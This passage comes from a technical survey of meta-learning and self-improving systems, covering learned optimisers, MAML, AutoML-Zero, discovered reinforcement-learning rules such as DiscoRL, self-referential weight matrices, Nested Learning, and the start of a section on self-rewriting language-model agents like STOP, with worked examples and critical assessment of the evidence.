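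In *Automating AI Research*, a doctoral thesis that Schmidhuber supervised, Kirsch (2025) accepts that fast learning from a few examples helps with similar problems but does not automate AI research. Kirsch therefore also worked on learning algorithms reusable on very different tasks, and on self-referential systems with no fixed outer loop to adjust them.

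## Learned update rules and discovered reinforcement learning algorithms (2016–2026)

The learning algorithm of an RL² network works only inside that network because it depends on the network's trained weights. Another branch of modern meta-learning produces rules that researchers can use to train other networks. Bengio's synaptic rule, which had seven parameters, was an early example. Since 2016, researchers have used neural networks as the rule or searched for one among short programs.

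### Learned optimisers

An optimiser is the procedure that turns the slope of the error into a change in the weights. Adam, a widely used optimiser designed by people, extends plain gradient descent by keeping running averages of each weight's past slopes and using them to scale the steps. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, let a neural network choose the steps:

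θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + *g*ₜ(∇*f*(θₜ), φ)

Here θₜ is the weights of the model being trained, ∇*f*(θₜ) is the slope of its error, and *g* is an LSTM with its own weights φ. The LSTM has a memory, so it can respond differently to the same slope at different times. For example, if a weight's slope has had the same sign for ten steps, a larger step may be safe. If the sign keeps flipping, the steps are probably overshooting.

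A model has too many weights for one small LSTM to handle together, so a separate copy of the LSTM handles each weight. The copies share the parameters φ but have their own memories, so the same optimiser can train a network of any size. In the outer loop, the LSTM trains a model for 100 steps, and Adam then adjusts φ to reduce the model's total error over those steps.

On the kinds of problems it was trained on, the LSTM beat Adam and three other standard optimisers, even after Andrychowicz and colleagues had tuned those optimisers' step sizes. An LSTM trained for 100 steps on a network with 20 hidden units also worked for 200 steps, and on networks with 40 hidden units or two hidden layers. It failed when the hidden units changed from sigmoids, which squeeze any sum into the range from 0 to 1, to ReLUs, which replace negative sums with 0 and leave positive ones unchanged. This was a serious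 limitation because ReLUs are among the most common units in deep learning.

### VeLO and its successors

In *VeLO* (2022), Metz, Harrison and colleagues at Google tried to overcome such failures with scale. A large LSTM processes each layer's weights as a group and generates the weights of a tiny network, which calculates the change to each individual weight. (Schmidhuber's slow network had similarly programmed a fast one in 1991.) VeLO's inputs include the current error and the fraction of the training run completed.

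The outer loop used evolution strategies. This method makes small random changes to the optimiser's weights, trains models to completion with each version, and uses the final errors to estimate which changes help. The practice tasks included training image classifiers, language models and other learned optimisers. Training took about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 of Google's TPU chips, or roughly 4,000 TPU-months.

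On 83 small test tasks, VeLO needed no tuning and always beat Adam with a tuned step size. On about half of them, Adam needed more than four times as many steps to reach the same error. VeLO also beat the best of 1,000 settings of a more elaborate optimiser on over 85% of the tasks. These tasks resembled the practice tasks, though, and the comparison used error on the training data, whereas users mostly care about performance on new data. Metz and colleagues also documented where VeLO broke down:

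| Situation | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Models with more than about 500 million parameters | Fell behind tuned optimisers; training of an 8-billion-parameter language model was unstable |
| More than about 200,000 steps | Became unreliable, and on one task the final error got worse |
| Extending a finished training run | The error often jumped or drifted upwards |
| Reinforcement learning | With one method a simulated ant walked, but less well than under Adam; with another it only stood still |

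VeLO also has to be given the number of training steps in advance. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) tested it on an independent benchmark and concluded that this number is a setting that needs tuning for each problem. On that benchmark, VeLO was not faster than competing optimisers and didn't reliably find better solutions.

Later work suggests that much of the computation used to train VeLO was unnecessary. *Celo2* (2026) describes an optimiser trained in 4.5 GPU-hours that beat both VeLO and a well-tuned version of Adam on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, a million times larger than its practice models. The optimiser in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) took 0.87 GPU-hours to train. After 250,000 steps it was still ahead of Adam on one small language model and about level with it on another. But Huang,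 Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, still say that learned optimisers often cannot compete with hand-designed ones. They attribute this to practice runs that are too short, and propose using more of the computation on the longer runs where the optimisers fail.

### MAML: learning where to start

Instead of learning a new rule, a system can learn initial weights from which ordinary gradient descent works quickly. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, called their method for this MAML. For each practice task, MAML takes one or a few steps of gradient descent from the shared starting weights θ. It then measures the error of the *adapted* weights on fresh examples and adjusts θ to reduce that error:

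θ′ᵢ = θ − α∇*L*ᵢ(θ)

θ ← θ − β∇Σ *L*ᵢ(θ′ᵢ)

The first line is the inner loop for task *i*, where *L*ᵢ is the task's error and α is the step size. The second line is the outer loop, which has its own step size β. The outer loop takes the slope with respect to the starting point θ, so it has to account for how θ affects the inner step.

Suppose a model has a single weight, θ, and two tasks. Task A has the error ½θ², which is lowest at θ = 0, and task B has the error (θ − 3)², which is lowest at θ = 3. With a step size of α = 0.5, one gradient step on A halves θ, and one on B moves it to 3 from any starting point. Ordinary training on both tasks at once would settle on θ = 2.

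| Starting weight | Total error before learning | Weight and error after one step on A | Weight and error after one step on B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1, error 0.5 | 3, error 0 |
| 0 | 0 + 9 = 9 | 0, error 0 | 3, error 0 |

Although θ = 0 gives a higher error if training stops there, it is the better starting point for further training. MAML moves θ towards 0 because the error on A after the inner step is ½(θ/2)² = θ²/8, which has a slope of θ/4, and the error on B after its step is always 0. Starting from θ = 2 with β = 1, the first outer step moves θ to 1.5 and the second moves it to 1.125.

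MAML set new records on two benchmarks for classifying images from a few examples, and sped up learning in reinforcement learning tasks. Schmidhuber's 1993 design had trained initial weights in much the same way, but its network would have made the later changes itself, whereas MAML uses gradient descent. MAML's starting weights fit only one network architecture, so they are less portable than a learned optimiser.

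### Evolving a learning algorithm from basic operations

*AutoML-Zero* (2020) evolves learning programs without assuming a neural network or gradients, both of which learned optimisers require. Each program has three parts: one sets up the memory, one makes predictions, and one updates the memory after each example. All three start out empty. Mutations insert, remove or alter basic mathematical operations, such as multiplying two vectors, and selection favours the programs that predict best after learning.

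In the first experiment, neural networks with random weights labelled the data, and evolution produced neural networks trained by gradient descent, rediscovering backpropagation for a small network. In the second, on image classification, the best programs also normalised their gradients and averaged their weights over time, as many modern methods do. In the third, evolution began with a working algorithm. It added something like dropout (randomly disabling parts of a network during training) when the task required protection against overfitting, and a step size that shrinks over time when the task required fast learning.

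These results are good evidence that a search can find well-known methods without being given them. They are weaker evidence about whether it can surpass those methods, since the tasks were small enough to score enormous numbers of programs. People also chose the operations, the tasks and the mutations. Unlike the programs in Schmidhuber's higher pools in 1987, AutoML-Zero's programs can't change how later programs mutate.

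### A network that learned backpropagation

Louis Kirsch and Schmidhuber showed in *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It* (2020) that a network can carry out backpropagation with no separate program to calculate gradients. They replaced each weight of an ordinary network with a tiny LSTM. The LSTMs all share the same few weights, but each has its own memory, which does the job of the weight it replaced. The LSTMs send messages both forwards and backwards through the network.

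In the earlier example, the connection has a weight of 0.5, an input of 2 and a target output of 3. Its LSTM stores 0.5 and sends 0.5 × 2 = 1 forwards. The error signal that comes back is 1 − 3 = −2. The LSTM multiplies this by the input and by a step size of 0.1 to get −0.4, then subtracts the result from the stored weight, which becomes 0.9. It also passes 0.5 × (−2) = −1 back to the previous layer. Kirsch and Schmidhuber trained the shared weights to imitate these operations. The whole network then learned by backpropagation just by running.

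That experiment copied a known algorithm. In others, the researchers trained the shared weights only to make the network learn well, and obtained algorithms that worked on unfamiliar datasets. These algorithms learned quickly by associating inputs with labels, quite unlike gradient descent. Sharing weights probably helps the algorithms transfer to new datasets, because a few weights that every connection uses can't easily store the solution to one dataset. An outer loop written by the researchers still set the shared weights, which stayed fixed while the network learned.

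### From learned objectives to learned predictions

Reinforcement learning leaves more to discover than supervised learning does, because the agent is not told the right action. Most hand-designed algorithms therefore learn a value function, which predicts future reward. Temporal-difference learning trains this function partly on its own later predictions, which is called bootstrapping. If an agent predicts a total reward of 5, then receives 1 and predicts 7 more, it moves its earlier prediction towards 8.

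In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021) searched through formulas for the error an agent should minimise and rediscovered temporal-difference learning. When they started from DQN, a standard algorithm based on Q-learning, they found two improved versions that resembled recent hand-designed fixes for DQN's tendency to overestimate values.

MetaGenRL, which Kirsch, Sjoerd van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber introduced in 2019, uses a neural network as the loss function instead of a fixed formula. Many agents learn by minimising the output of this shared network, and an outer loop uses gradients to adjust the network so that the agents earn more reward. The learned loss function could train new agents in environments quite different from those used to create it, and it sometimes beat human-designed algorithms. During meta-training, though, MetaGenRL relied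 on a conventional value function to estimate which changes would increase reward.

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Learned Policy Gradient, a learned update rule that also determines what the agent predicts. Each agent outputs a set of predictions with no assigned meaning, and the rule determines how they change and how they influence the policy. Meta-training produced an alternative to value functions and a form of bootstrapping. Although the rule was meta-trained only on toy environments, agents trained with it learned to play Atari video games reasonably well.

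Learned update rules are hard to read, but people can sometimes extract an idea from them. In *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, researchers trained one component of an otherwise conventional algorithm, worked out what it did, and wrote a new algorithm that expressed it as an ordinary formula. Language models can now write candidate rules directly as code, as in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026).

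### DiscoRL

DeepMind's DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, is the most successful discovered rule so far. It replaces the usual equations with a "meta-network", which takes an agent's recent actions, rewards and predictions as input and outputs the action probabilities and predictions that the agent should have produced. The agent's weights are then adjusted to bring its outputs closer to these targets. As with the Learned Policy Gradient, some of the predictions have no predefined meaning.

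Suppose an agent chooses "left" and "right" with equal probability, and the meta-network sets a target probability of 0.7 for "left". One update might raise that probability from 0.5 to 0.55. If the agent then receives more reward, the outer loop adjusts the meta-network to set similar targets in similar situations. It calculates the adjustment from a "meta-gradient", which it finds by tracing the reward back through the agent's updates to the meta-network's weights.

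A large population of agents, each in its own environment, shares one meta-network, whose initial weights are random. The outer loop combines their meta-gradients. It also replaces agents after lifetimes of 20 million to 200 million steps, so the rule has to work for new agents as well as experienced ones. Tracing rewards through so many updates takes a lot of memory. Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, reduced the memory needed more than tenfold by reorganising the calculation.

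The first version, Disco57, was learned from 57 Atari games. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), new agents trained with it reached an interquartile mean of 13.86 on those games, higher than any earlier hand-designed rule. This measure is the average of the middle half of the scores, where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. The agents started from scratch, but the rule had been learned from the same games, so the comparison somewhat favours Disco57.

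The results on unseen environments are therefore more important. Disco57 also worked well on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and on the survival game Crafter and the dungeon game NetHack. Oh and colleagues then added ProcGen and a set of 3D tasks to the training environments. The new version, Disco103, was stronger, which suggests that a wider variety of environments produces a better rule. They also found that the predictions had come to indicate upcoming large rewards and how uncertain the agent's future choices would be.

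*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) reports that discovering Disco103 took 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours, or about 123,000 core-hours. The best version of Disco57 emerged after about 600 million steps per game, or 34 billion in total.

### Independent tests of DiscoRL

Gaspard repeated the discovery procedure on a small budget to test whether it needs games designed by people. He replaced them with sixteen games whose rules came from random neural networks. After 225 million steps, the resulting rule trained better agents than the untrained meta-network did on all 26 test games, including six designed by people. But its agents scored below DQN on all six.

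Disco103 beat DQN on only two of the six tests, and on one of those the margin was smaller than the spread between runs. The tests used small networks and 4 million steps per agent, conditions very different from those in which Disco103 was discovered, so they don't contradict DeepMind's results. But they show that Disco103's advantage over DQN, an algorithm from the previous decade, depends on the setting.

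Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, examined how Disco103 changes during an agent's life. The meta-network's weights are fixed, but its memory carries over from one update to the next. In Catch, a simple game, agents learned well when Luo multiplied all rewards by anything from a thousandth to a thousand. When Luo erased the memory after every update, agents no longer learned well from rewards smaller than normal. The memory therefore lets the rule adapt to the scale of the rewards, much as the 2016 networks adapted their learning rates.

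Luo also swapped the effects of the actions partway through the game. Disco103 seemed to recover much faster than DQN, but DQN was still training on a large store of experience from before the swap. With stores of equal size, DQN did slightly better, which suggests that the earlier gap came from the training data rather than the learning rules.

In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) paired Disco103 agents with partners that were also learning. In one short navigation experiment, the team's score rose by 1.07, but the Disco103 agent did slightly worse than before when tested with the original version of its partner. In a cooking game, Disco103 agents scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners. Agents trained with a standard hand-designed method scored 2.99, having settled into habits that suited only their own partners.

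### Who designed the outer loop

The systems differ a lot in what they can change, but people wrote the outermost optimiser of each one:

| | What can change | What decides | Outer optimiser, which stays fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM optimiser (2016) | The rule for updating weights | Error during practice runs | Adam |
| VeLO | The same | Error at the end of practice runs | Evolution strategies |
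| MAML | The starting weights | Error after a few steps | Gradient descent |
| AutoML-Zero | The whole learning program | Accuracy after learning | Evolution with fixed mutations |
| Learned backpropagation | The shared weights of the tiny LSTMs | Match with backpropagation, or error after learning | A conventional training procedure |
| MetaGenRL, Learned Policy Gradient, DiscoRL | The rule that trains agents | The agents' reward | Gradient methods |

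None of these rules can rewrite itself while it trains a model, but people can add more levels above it. In *Gradient Descent: The Ultimate Optimizer*, Chandra, Meijer and colleagues (2019) used gradient descent to tune its own step size, then to tune the step size of that tuning process, and so on. The more levels they added, the less the choice of the top step size mattered. This makes tuning easier, but someone still has to write the top level, as in meta-evolution.

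### Optimisers that train themselves

A learned optimiser is a neural network, so in principle it can replace Adam in the outer loop that trains it, which could make the improvement recursive. Researchers at Google tried this three times.

*Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2020) described the first attempt to use a learned optimiser to train other optimisers. The researchers used Adam to train an optimiser on about 6,000 tasks, then froze it and used it to train new optimisers from scratch. It did this about as well as Adam for 10,000 steps, after which the new optimisers got worse. Metz and colleagues compared the result to the first time a compiler can compile its own code. The result was surprising because training an optimiser was unlike any of the tasks the original had practised on. But an optimiser that only matches Adam at training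 optimisers gives the next generation no advantage over using Adam.

*Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes ten learned optimisers that started with random weights and trained one another, with no hand-designed optimiser updating the weights at any level. About every three hours, a procedure called population-based training compared two of them on 100 tasks and kept the better one's weights, along with the optimiser that had been training it. Half the time, it then replaced that trainer with another from the population.

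At first, the optimisers made hardly any progress or became unstable. After several days, they were about as good as Adam with one step size for all tasks. Training then sped up, and by the end of ten days on a cluster of 500,000 processor cores, they outperformed Adam even with its step size tuned for each task.

This is the best evidence of recursive improvement among learned optimisers. The optimisers could not have trained one another well with their initial random weights, so they must have become better trainers along the way. It is less clear how much of the acceleration came from this improvement, because progress in meta-learning often speeds up suddenly even when the outer loop is fixed, as Kirsch and colleagues later saw with transformers. A useful control would have frozen the trainers halfway through while the other optimisers continued to learn. The final comparison also used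 the same kinds of tasks as training. Population-based training, which people designed and the optimisers could not change, selected which optimisers survived.

The third attempt used VeLO to train a new optimiser with the same architecture, on about 4,000 machines. The error fell at first, but training diverged after about 500 steps. VeLO could train an older, simpler type of optimiser for three days, and the result matched tuned Adam on more than half of the tasks but improved no further. Metz, Harrison and colleagues concluded that self-improving optimisers were "currently out of reach". They thought the task was too different from VeLO's training tasks, although those had included training other learned optimisers.

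*The Agentic Scientist* (2026) uses coding agents built on language models to rewrite the outer loop. The agents write programs that meta-train an evolutionary search algorithm by adjusting its parameters on practice problems with CMA-ES, a standard method designed by people. Each program's score depends on how well the resulting algorithm trains a simulated robot ant, a task outside the practice set. People therefore no longer design the whole outer loop, but they still chose the test used to compare programs, and the agents don't rewrite themselves.

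## The return of self-referential neural networks (2020–2026)

Schmidhuber's 1993 network could change all of its own weights, but he published no experiments with it, and training such a network took too much computation unless it was small. Almost thirty years later, his group at IDSIA rebuilt the design with parts from the transformer. The work began with the discovery that one kind of transformer is a fast-weight network.

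### Linear transformers as fast-weight networks

An ordinary transformer keeps a key and a value for every item, so its memory grows with the context. Linear transformers avoid this by replacing the softmax step with a simpler function. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) showed that, apart from normalisation, these models are equivalent to the 1991 system in which a slow network writes outer products into fast weights.

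The proof mostly changes the order of multiplication. In the earlier example of attention without softmax, the keys were 1 and 2, the values were 2 and 4, and the query was 3. The result was 2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3) = 30, which equals (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) × 3 = 10 × 3. The 10 is a fast weight. The model can add the product of each new key and value to this weight and discard the pair, so the memory stays the same size.

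A fixed-size memory eventually fills up. Stored pairs interfere with each other unless their keys are at right angles, and a space with 64 dimensions has room for only 64 such keys. When Schlag and colleagues tested a linear transformer with 64-dimensional keys, errors began at about 60 pairs, compared with more than 500 for ordinary attention.

Adding also makes it hard to correct a stored value. If the memory returns 5 for some key and the right value is now 8, adding 8 gives 13. Schlag and colleagues therefore used the delta rule, which writes only the difference between the new value and the stored one:

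*W*ₜ = *W*ₜ₋₁ + β(*v* − *W*ₜ₋₁*k*) ⊗ *k*

Here *W* is the grid of fast weights, ⊗ is the outer product, and β is a learning rate that the slow network sets for each input. In the example, the memory then returns 8 if β is 1, or 6.5 if β is 0.5.

The table shows results for models with about 90 million parameters on a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. Transformer-XL is a transformer designed for long texts.

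| | Perplexity with a limited context | With an unlimited context |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary transformer | 29.6 | – |
| Linear transformer | 33.0 | Over 260 |
| Linear transformer with the delta rule | 31.5 | 29.4 |
| Transformer-XL with the same amount of memory | – | 65.5 |
| Transformer-XL with 48 times as much memory | – | 25.5 |

The Delta Network, the version that uses the delta rule, changes its fast weights as it processes its input, but its slow weights stay fixed after training. *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) describes an extension in which another network changes the slow weights, though the top network's weights are still fixed.

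### A matrix that rewrites itself

Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, collapsed the stack into one matrix, as Schmidhuber had done in 1993. The matrix *W* produces the output *y* for an input *x*, and also the key *k*, the query *q* and the learning rate β for changing itself:

*y*, *k*, *q*, β = *W*ₜ₋₁φ(*x*)

*old* = *W*ₜ₋₁φ(*k*)

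*new* = *W*ₜ₋₁φ(*q*)

*W*ₜ = *W*ₜ₋₁ + σ(β)(*new* − *old*) ⊗ φ(*k*)

The function φ turns a vector into positive numbers that add up to 1, and σ maps β to a value between 0 and 1. The key selects what to change, like the "modifying" units in the 1993 network, and the query selects what to read, like the "analysing" units. The 1993 network addressed one weight at a time, whereas an outer product can change the whole matrix in one step.

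Suppose the input has two numbers and so does the output, so that a two-by-two block of *W* produces the output. One more row produces β. Let φ(*x*) and φ(*k*) both be (1, 0), and let φ(*q*) be (0, 1). The first column of the β row contains 0, so β is 0 and σ(β) is 0.5. The key then selects the first column and the query selects the second, so the first column moves halfway towards the second:

| Row | Before | After |
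| --- | --- | --- |
| Output 1 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Output 2 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 |
| β | 0, 2 | 1, 2 |

If the same input arrives again, the output is (2, 1) instead of (1, 2). The learning rate also rises, from 0.5 to σ(1) = 0.73, so the matrix has changed how strongly it will change itself next time. The rows that produce the key and query, omitted here, change in the same way.

Every update recombines columns that the matrix already has, so a matrix of zeros could never change. The initial weights therefore matter a great deal, and they are the only weights in the layer that gradient descent trains. The matrix returns to them at the start of each episode. (The full system uses four learning rates, one each for the rows that produce outputs, keys, queries and learning rates.)

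### Results with and without self-modification

Irie and colleagues first tested the self-referential matrix on classifying images into five new classes, given a few labelled examples of each. With five examples per class, it classified 61.4% of new images correctly. The Delta Network, which had about 50% more parameters, reached 62.7%, MAML reached 63.1%, and the best specialised method reached 67.1%.

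In the next test, the task changed partway through from handwritten characters to photographs. The self-referential matrix scored 53.3% on the photographs and the Delta Network 50.4%. Irie and colleagues attribute the advantage to rapid adaptation. But the advantage was nearly as large when the photographs came first, before any change of task (53.5% and 50.7%), so almost all of it has some other cause. On the characters, the advantage was 0.1 percentage points when they came first and 0.7 when they came second.

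In the most informative experiment, Irie and colleagues trained a single agent on six ProcGen games for 300 million steps, then tested it on new levels. One comparison agent had the same matrix with its self-modification removed and almost the same number of parameters.

| | Score on training levels | Score on new levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network without memory | 22.5 | 16.4 |
| LSTM | 28.3 | 15.7 |
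| Matrix without self-modification | 27.0 | 15.3 |
| Delta Network | 35.0 | 18.6 |
| Self-referential matrix | 34.6 | 20.0 |

Self-modification clearly helped, and most of the gain disappeared when Irie and colleagues reset the matrix every 50 steps. But the Delta Network achieved most of the same gain while changing only its fast weights. It scored 1.4 points lower than the self-referential matrix on new levels, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of either result. The experiment is therefore good evidence for changing weights during a task, but only weak evidence for also changing the rule that updates them. The self-referential matrix could vary its learning rates, but they stayed between 0.50 and 0.65.

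### Selection instead of an outer optimiser

Gradient descent still set the initial weights in these experiments. Kirsch and Schmidhuber wanted to remove this outer optimiser. In *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* (2022), they point out that if an outer optimiser trains a self-referential network, the network can't compute anything that a large enough recurrent network with fixed weights can't. The fixed-weight network can store the self-referential network's weights in its memory and update them there.

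Without an outer optimiser, any weight that the network can't change keeps its random starting value. Kirsch and Schmidhuber acknowledge that a network with such fixed weights might still work, but they chose one that could change all of its weights, using a version of the 2022 matrix.

Their method, fitness monotonic execution, starts with one random network and repeats three steps:

1. Choose a stored version of the network, favouring those with a higher average reward.
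2. Run it for 1,000 steps, during which it changes its own weights.
3. Store the changed version, without deleting the one it came from.

No separate procedure mutates the weights. The agent's actions and the environment involve chance, so two runs of the same version can end with different weights. The store holds up to 100 recent versions in each of 100 performance bands.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber compared the self-modifying network with hill climbing, run the same way but with random noise of a tuned size in place of the self-modifications. On a two-armed bandit where one arm always gave a reward of 1 and the other gave none, the network learned to choose the right arm after about 40 rounds of modification and selection. Hill climbing did equally well. On Cartpole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, the network improved faster than hill climbing and eventually balanced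 the pole for about 100 steps. This is a modest result, since the usual versions of the task last 200 or 500 steps.

In a third test, the good and bad arms of the bandit swapped at random times. The networks learned to switch arms only if the reward was one of their inputs, so selection alone had produced networks that learn from reward.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber interpret the Cartpole result as a sign that selection favours good ways of self-modifying as well as good policies. But outer products may simply make more useful random changes than independent noise on every weight. Comparing how much the same policy improves with modification rules from early and late in a run would help to separate the two explanations.

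People still chose the network's architecture, the reward, the length of each run and the rule for selecting versions. Kirsch and Schmidhuber leave open whether their method is a minimal meta-optimiser. The method closely resembles Spector's autoconstructive evolution, in which programs produced their own offspring and a fixed procedure selected the parents.

### Why selection has to keep more than one version

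Lu, Towers and Foerster (2023), in *Arbitrary Order Meta-Learning with Simple Population-Based Evolution*, studied when selection favours good ways of improving. Each individual in their model is a list of numbers. The first number, *x*₀, is its fitness. In every generation, each number increases by the next one in the list, plus some random noise:

*x*ᵢ ← *x*ᵢ + *x*ᵢ₊₁ + noise

Thus *x*₁ is the speed at which fitness improves, *x*₂ is the speed at which *x*₁ improves, and so on. Suppose A starts with (10, 1, 0) and B with (10, 0, 3). Without noise, their fitness develops as follows:

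| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 13 | 19 |

If only the best individual survives each generation, B dies out after the first, before its higher *x*₂ affects fitness. If two survive, B's descendants soon take over. Lu and colleagues proved that selection favours these higher-order numbers only if more than one individual survives. This supports Kirsch and Schmidhuber's decision to keep many versions of their network.

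Lu and colleagues also tried a self-referential version, in which each update doubles the last number. Fitness then grew exponentially, with each gain about twice the previous one, so *r* in Good's argument is about 2. But they had written the doubling into the update rule, so the result doesn't show that a learning system would achieve such growth. They say this form of self-reference is probably unsuitable for most problems.

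More levels didn't always help when the task was to predict the next value of a function. For *t*², the average error fell from 13 million with no extra numbers to 7.5 with one, 0.77 with two and 0.56 with three. For a straight line, one extra number was best, and the error rose from 0.00037 with one to 0.05 with three. A straight line rises at a constant rate, so the second and third numbers only added noise.

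### Learning without forgetting

Neural networks usually lose old skills when they train on new tasks, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms*, Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023) trained self-referential matrices to avoid this. The network sees examples from task A and then from task B, changing its weights as it goes. The outer loop minimizes the sum of three errors, which are the error on A after learning A and the errors on A and B after learning both.

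Without the third error, accuracy on the first task fell to about 20% after the network learned the second, no better than guessing among five classes. This forgetting appeared during training just as the network became able to learn the second kind of task. Algorithms that overwrite old knowledge are apparently easier for gradient descent to find.

A standard test divides the ten handwritten digits into five tasks with two digits each. When the network had to choose among all ten digits at the end, the self-referential network scored 84.3%, compared with 79.0% for the best earlier method and 19.5% for plain gradient descent. In the easier version, where it only had to identify which of a task's two digits was shown, it scored 84.5%. The best hand-designed method scored 71.0%, but it had not been trained on other sequences of tasks beforehand.

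The approach worked less well on harder images. The better of two leading methods that adapt a large pretrained vision model scored 86.5% and 88.1% on two benchmarks. Irie and colleagues added self-referential layers to the same kind of model and scored 68.3% and 61.5% on versions of those benchmarks that they had simplified to two classes per task. They note that their training objective could work with any sequence-processing network, so these results support the objective more than self-reference.

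### Nested Learning and Hope

In *Nested Learning* (2025), Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, mainly at Google, scaled self-modification up to language models with over a billion parameters. They describe a model and its training as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. One of the two parts of their architecture, Hope, is a self-modifying module with several memories, each a small neural network. One memory stores content, and others produce the keys, values, learning rates and retention factors that control how all the memories change.

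For each memory *M*, the update is:

*M* ← *M*(α*I* − η*kk*ᵀ) − η∇*L*(*M*; *k*, *M*(*v*))

Here α is the retention factor, η is the learning rate, *I* is the identity matrix, and *L* is the squared difference between *M*(*k*) and *M*(*v*). In this form, the first term applies directly only to memories that are single matrices. Each memory generates its own target, *M*(*v*), from the shared value *v*. A fixed projection still produces the queries, and the outer loop trains the memories' initial states.

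The second part is a chain of ordinary network blocks that update at different rates, so some retain information longer than others. In their continual-learning tests with Meta's Llama 3 models, Behrouz and colleagues used this part without the self-modifying module, so the results aren't evidence for self-modification.

The 2022 matrix has to finish each update before it processes the next item, which makes training slow. Hope divides text into chunks and refreshes its keys, values and learning rates only between chunks, so it can process items within a chunk in parallel. The table compares models with 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Titans is an earlier Google design with a memory that learns as the model processes text.

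| | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average score on reasoning tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 17.92 | 53.4 |
| Titans | 15.60 | 56.8 |
| Hope | 14.39 | 58.0 |

Transformers remained better than Hope at retrieving specific details. On one recall test, the transformer scored 67.3 and Hope 41.9. Hope solved some tasks that the transformer could not, such as determining whether a string contains an even number of 1s. An LSTM also solved them, so recurrence is enough to explain Hope's success.

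Behrouz and colleagues also removed parts of Hope one at a time. Without the memory that generates keys, perplexity rose from 12.24 to 13.77 and the reasoning score fell from 58.1 to 56.9. Removing the chain of blocks raised perplexity only to 13.04 and lowered the score to 57.3. These results are the best evidence that self-modification can help a language model.

Applying Hope's method to images showed that its memories can grow out of control. The memories determine their own updates, so growth in one step can cause more growth in the next. If each step multiplied a memory by 1.1, it would be about 190 million times as large after 200 steps. In *VisionHOPE*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) limited the size of each update and proved that this limit prevents such growth. They describe the results on three standard image benchmarks as "competitive".

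### The cost of self-modification

None of these experiments shows self-modification beating ordinary training with the same amount of computation. In the ProcGen experiment, every agent trained for the same number of steps, but the agents ran at different speeds. At 1,700 steps per second, the self-referential matrix takes about 49 hours to process 300 million steps. The Delta Network takes about 36 hours at 2,300 steps per second, and the network without memory takes about 24 hours at 3,500. With 13 more hours of training, the Delta Network might have closed the gap of 1.4 points.

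The Hope comparison matched parameters and training text, but Hope also has to update its memories as it reads. The Cartpole comparison between fitness monotonic execution and hill climbing was fairer, since both methods ran the same kind of network. But hill climbing is a much weaker competitor than standard reinforcement learning.

The experiments also do not test recursive improvement. In 2022, Irie and colleagues planned to design tasks that specifically measure self-improvement. In their later work on continual learning, they mention "learning acceleration" (earlier learning speeding up later learning) but concentrate on accuracy and forgetting. The long series of unfamiliar tasks suggested earlier for in-context learners would also test recursive improvement, especially if the learner were compared with a copy whose update rule is frozen partway through.

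Ren and colleagues argue that earlier self-improving systems were held back by having to search through raw weights or low-level code. In their view, language models ease this problem by proposing changes in natural language.

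## Language model agents that rewrite their own code (2023–2026)

A search that edits programs at random wastes almost all of its time. If an improvement takes 40 characters of new code, and each character is picked at random from an alphabet of 100, the right 40 turn up about once in 10⁸⁰ attempts. Lenat and Spector improved the odds by using code that is harder to break, but most of their systems' edits were still nearly random. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of human code which continuations are likely, and its input can include a description of the goal. It might write the same 40 characters once in fifty attempts. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes such models as "intelligent mutation operators".

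A language model only produces text. A scaffold, meaning the code, prompts, memory and tools around the model, turns it into an agent that can run programs and edit files. An agent can improve through changes to its model or its scaffold. According to Ren and colleagues, changes to the model's weights are slower but more stable, while changes to the scaffold are faster and easier to reverse. Most self-editing agents change only the scaffold, which is ordinary code.

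### STOP: an improver that improves itself

The Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, starts with a short program that improves other programs. This "improver" takes a piece of code and a scoring function, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, pointed out that the improver is itself a piece of code, so it can work on itself if something scores improvers. They scored an improver *I* by the average quality of the solutions it produces on *n* practice tasks:

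*û*(*I*) = (1/*n*) Σ *u*(*I*(*u*, *s*, *L*))

*Iₜ* = *Iₜ*₋₁(*û*, *Iₜ*₋₁, *L*)

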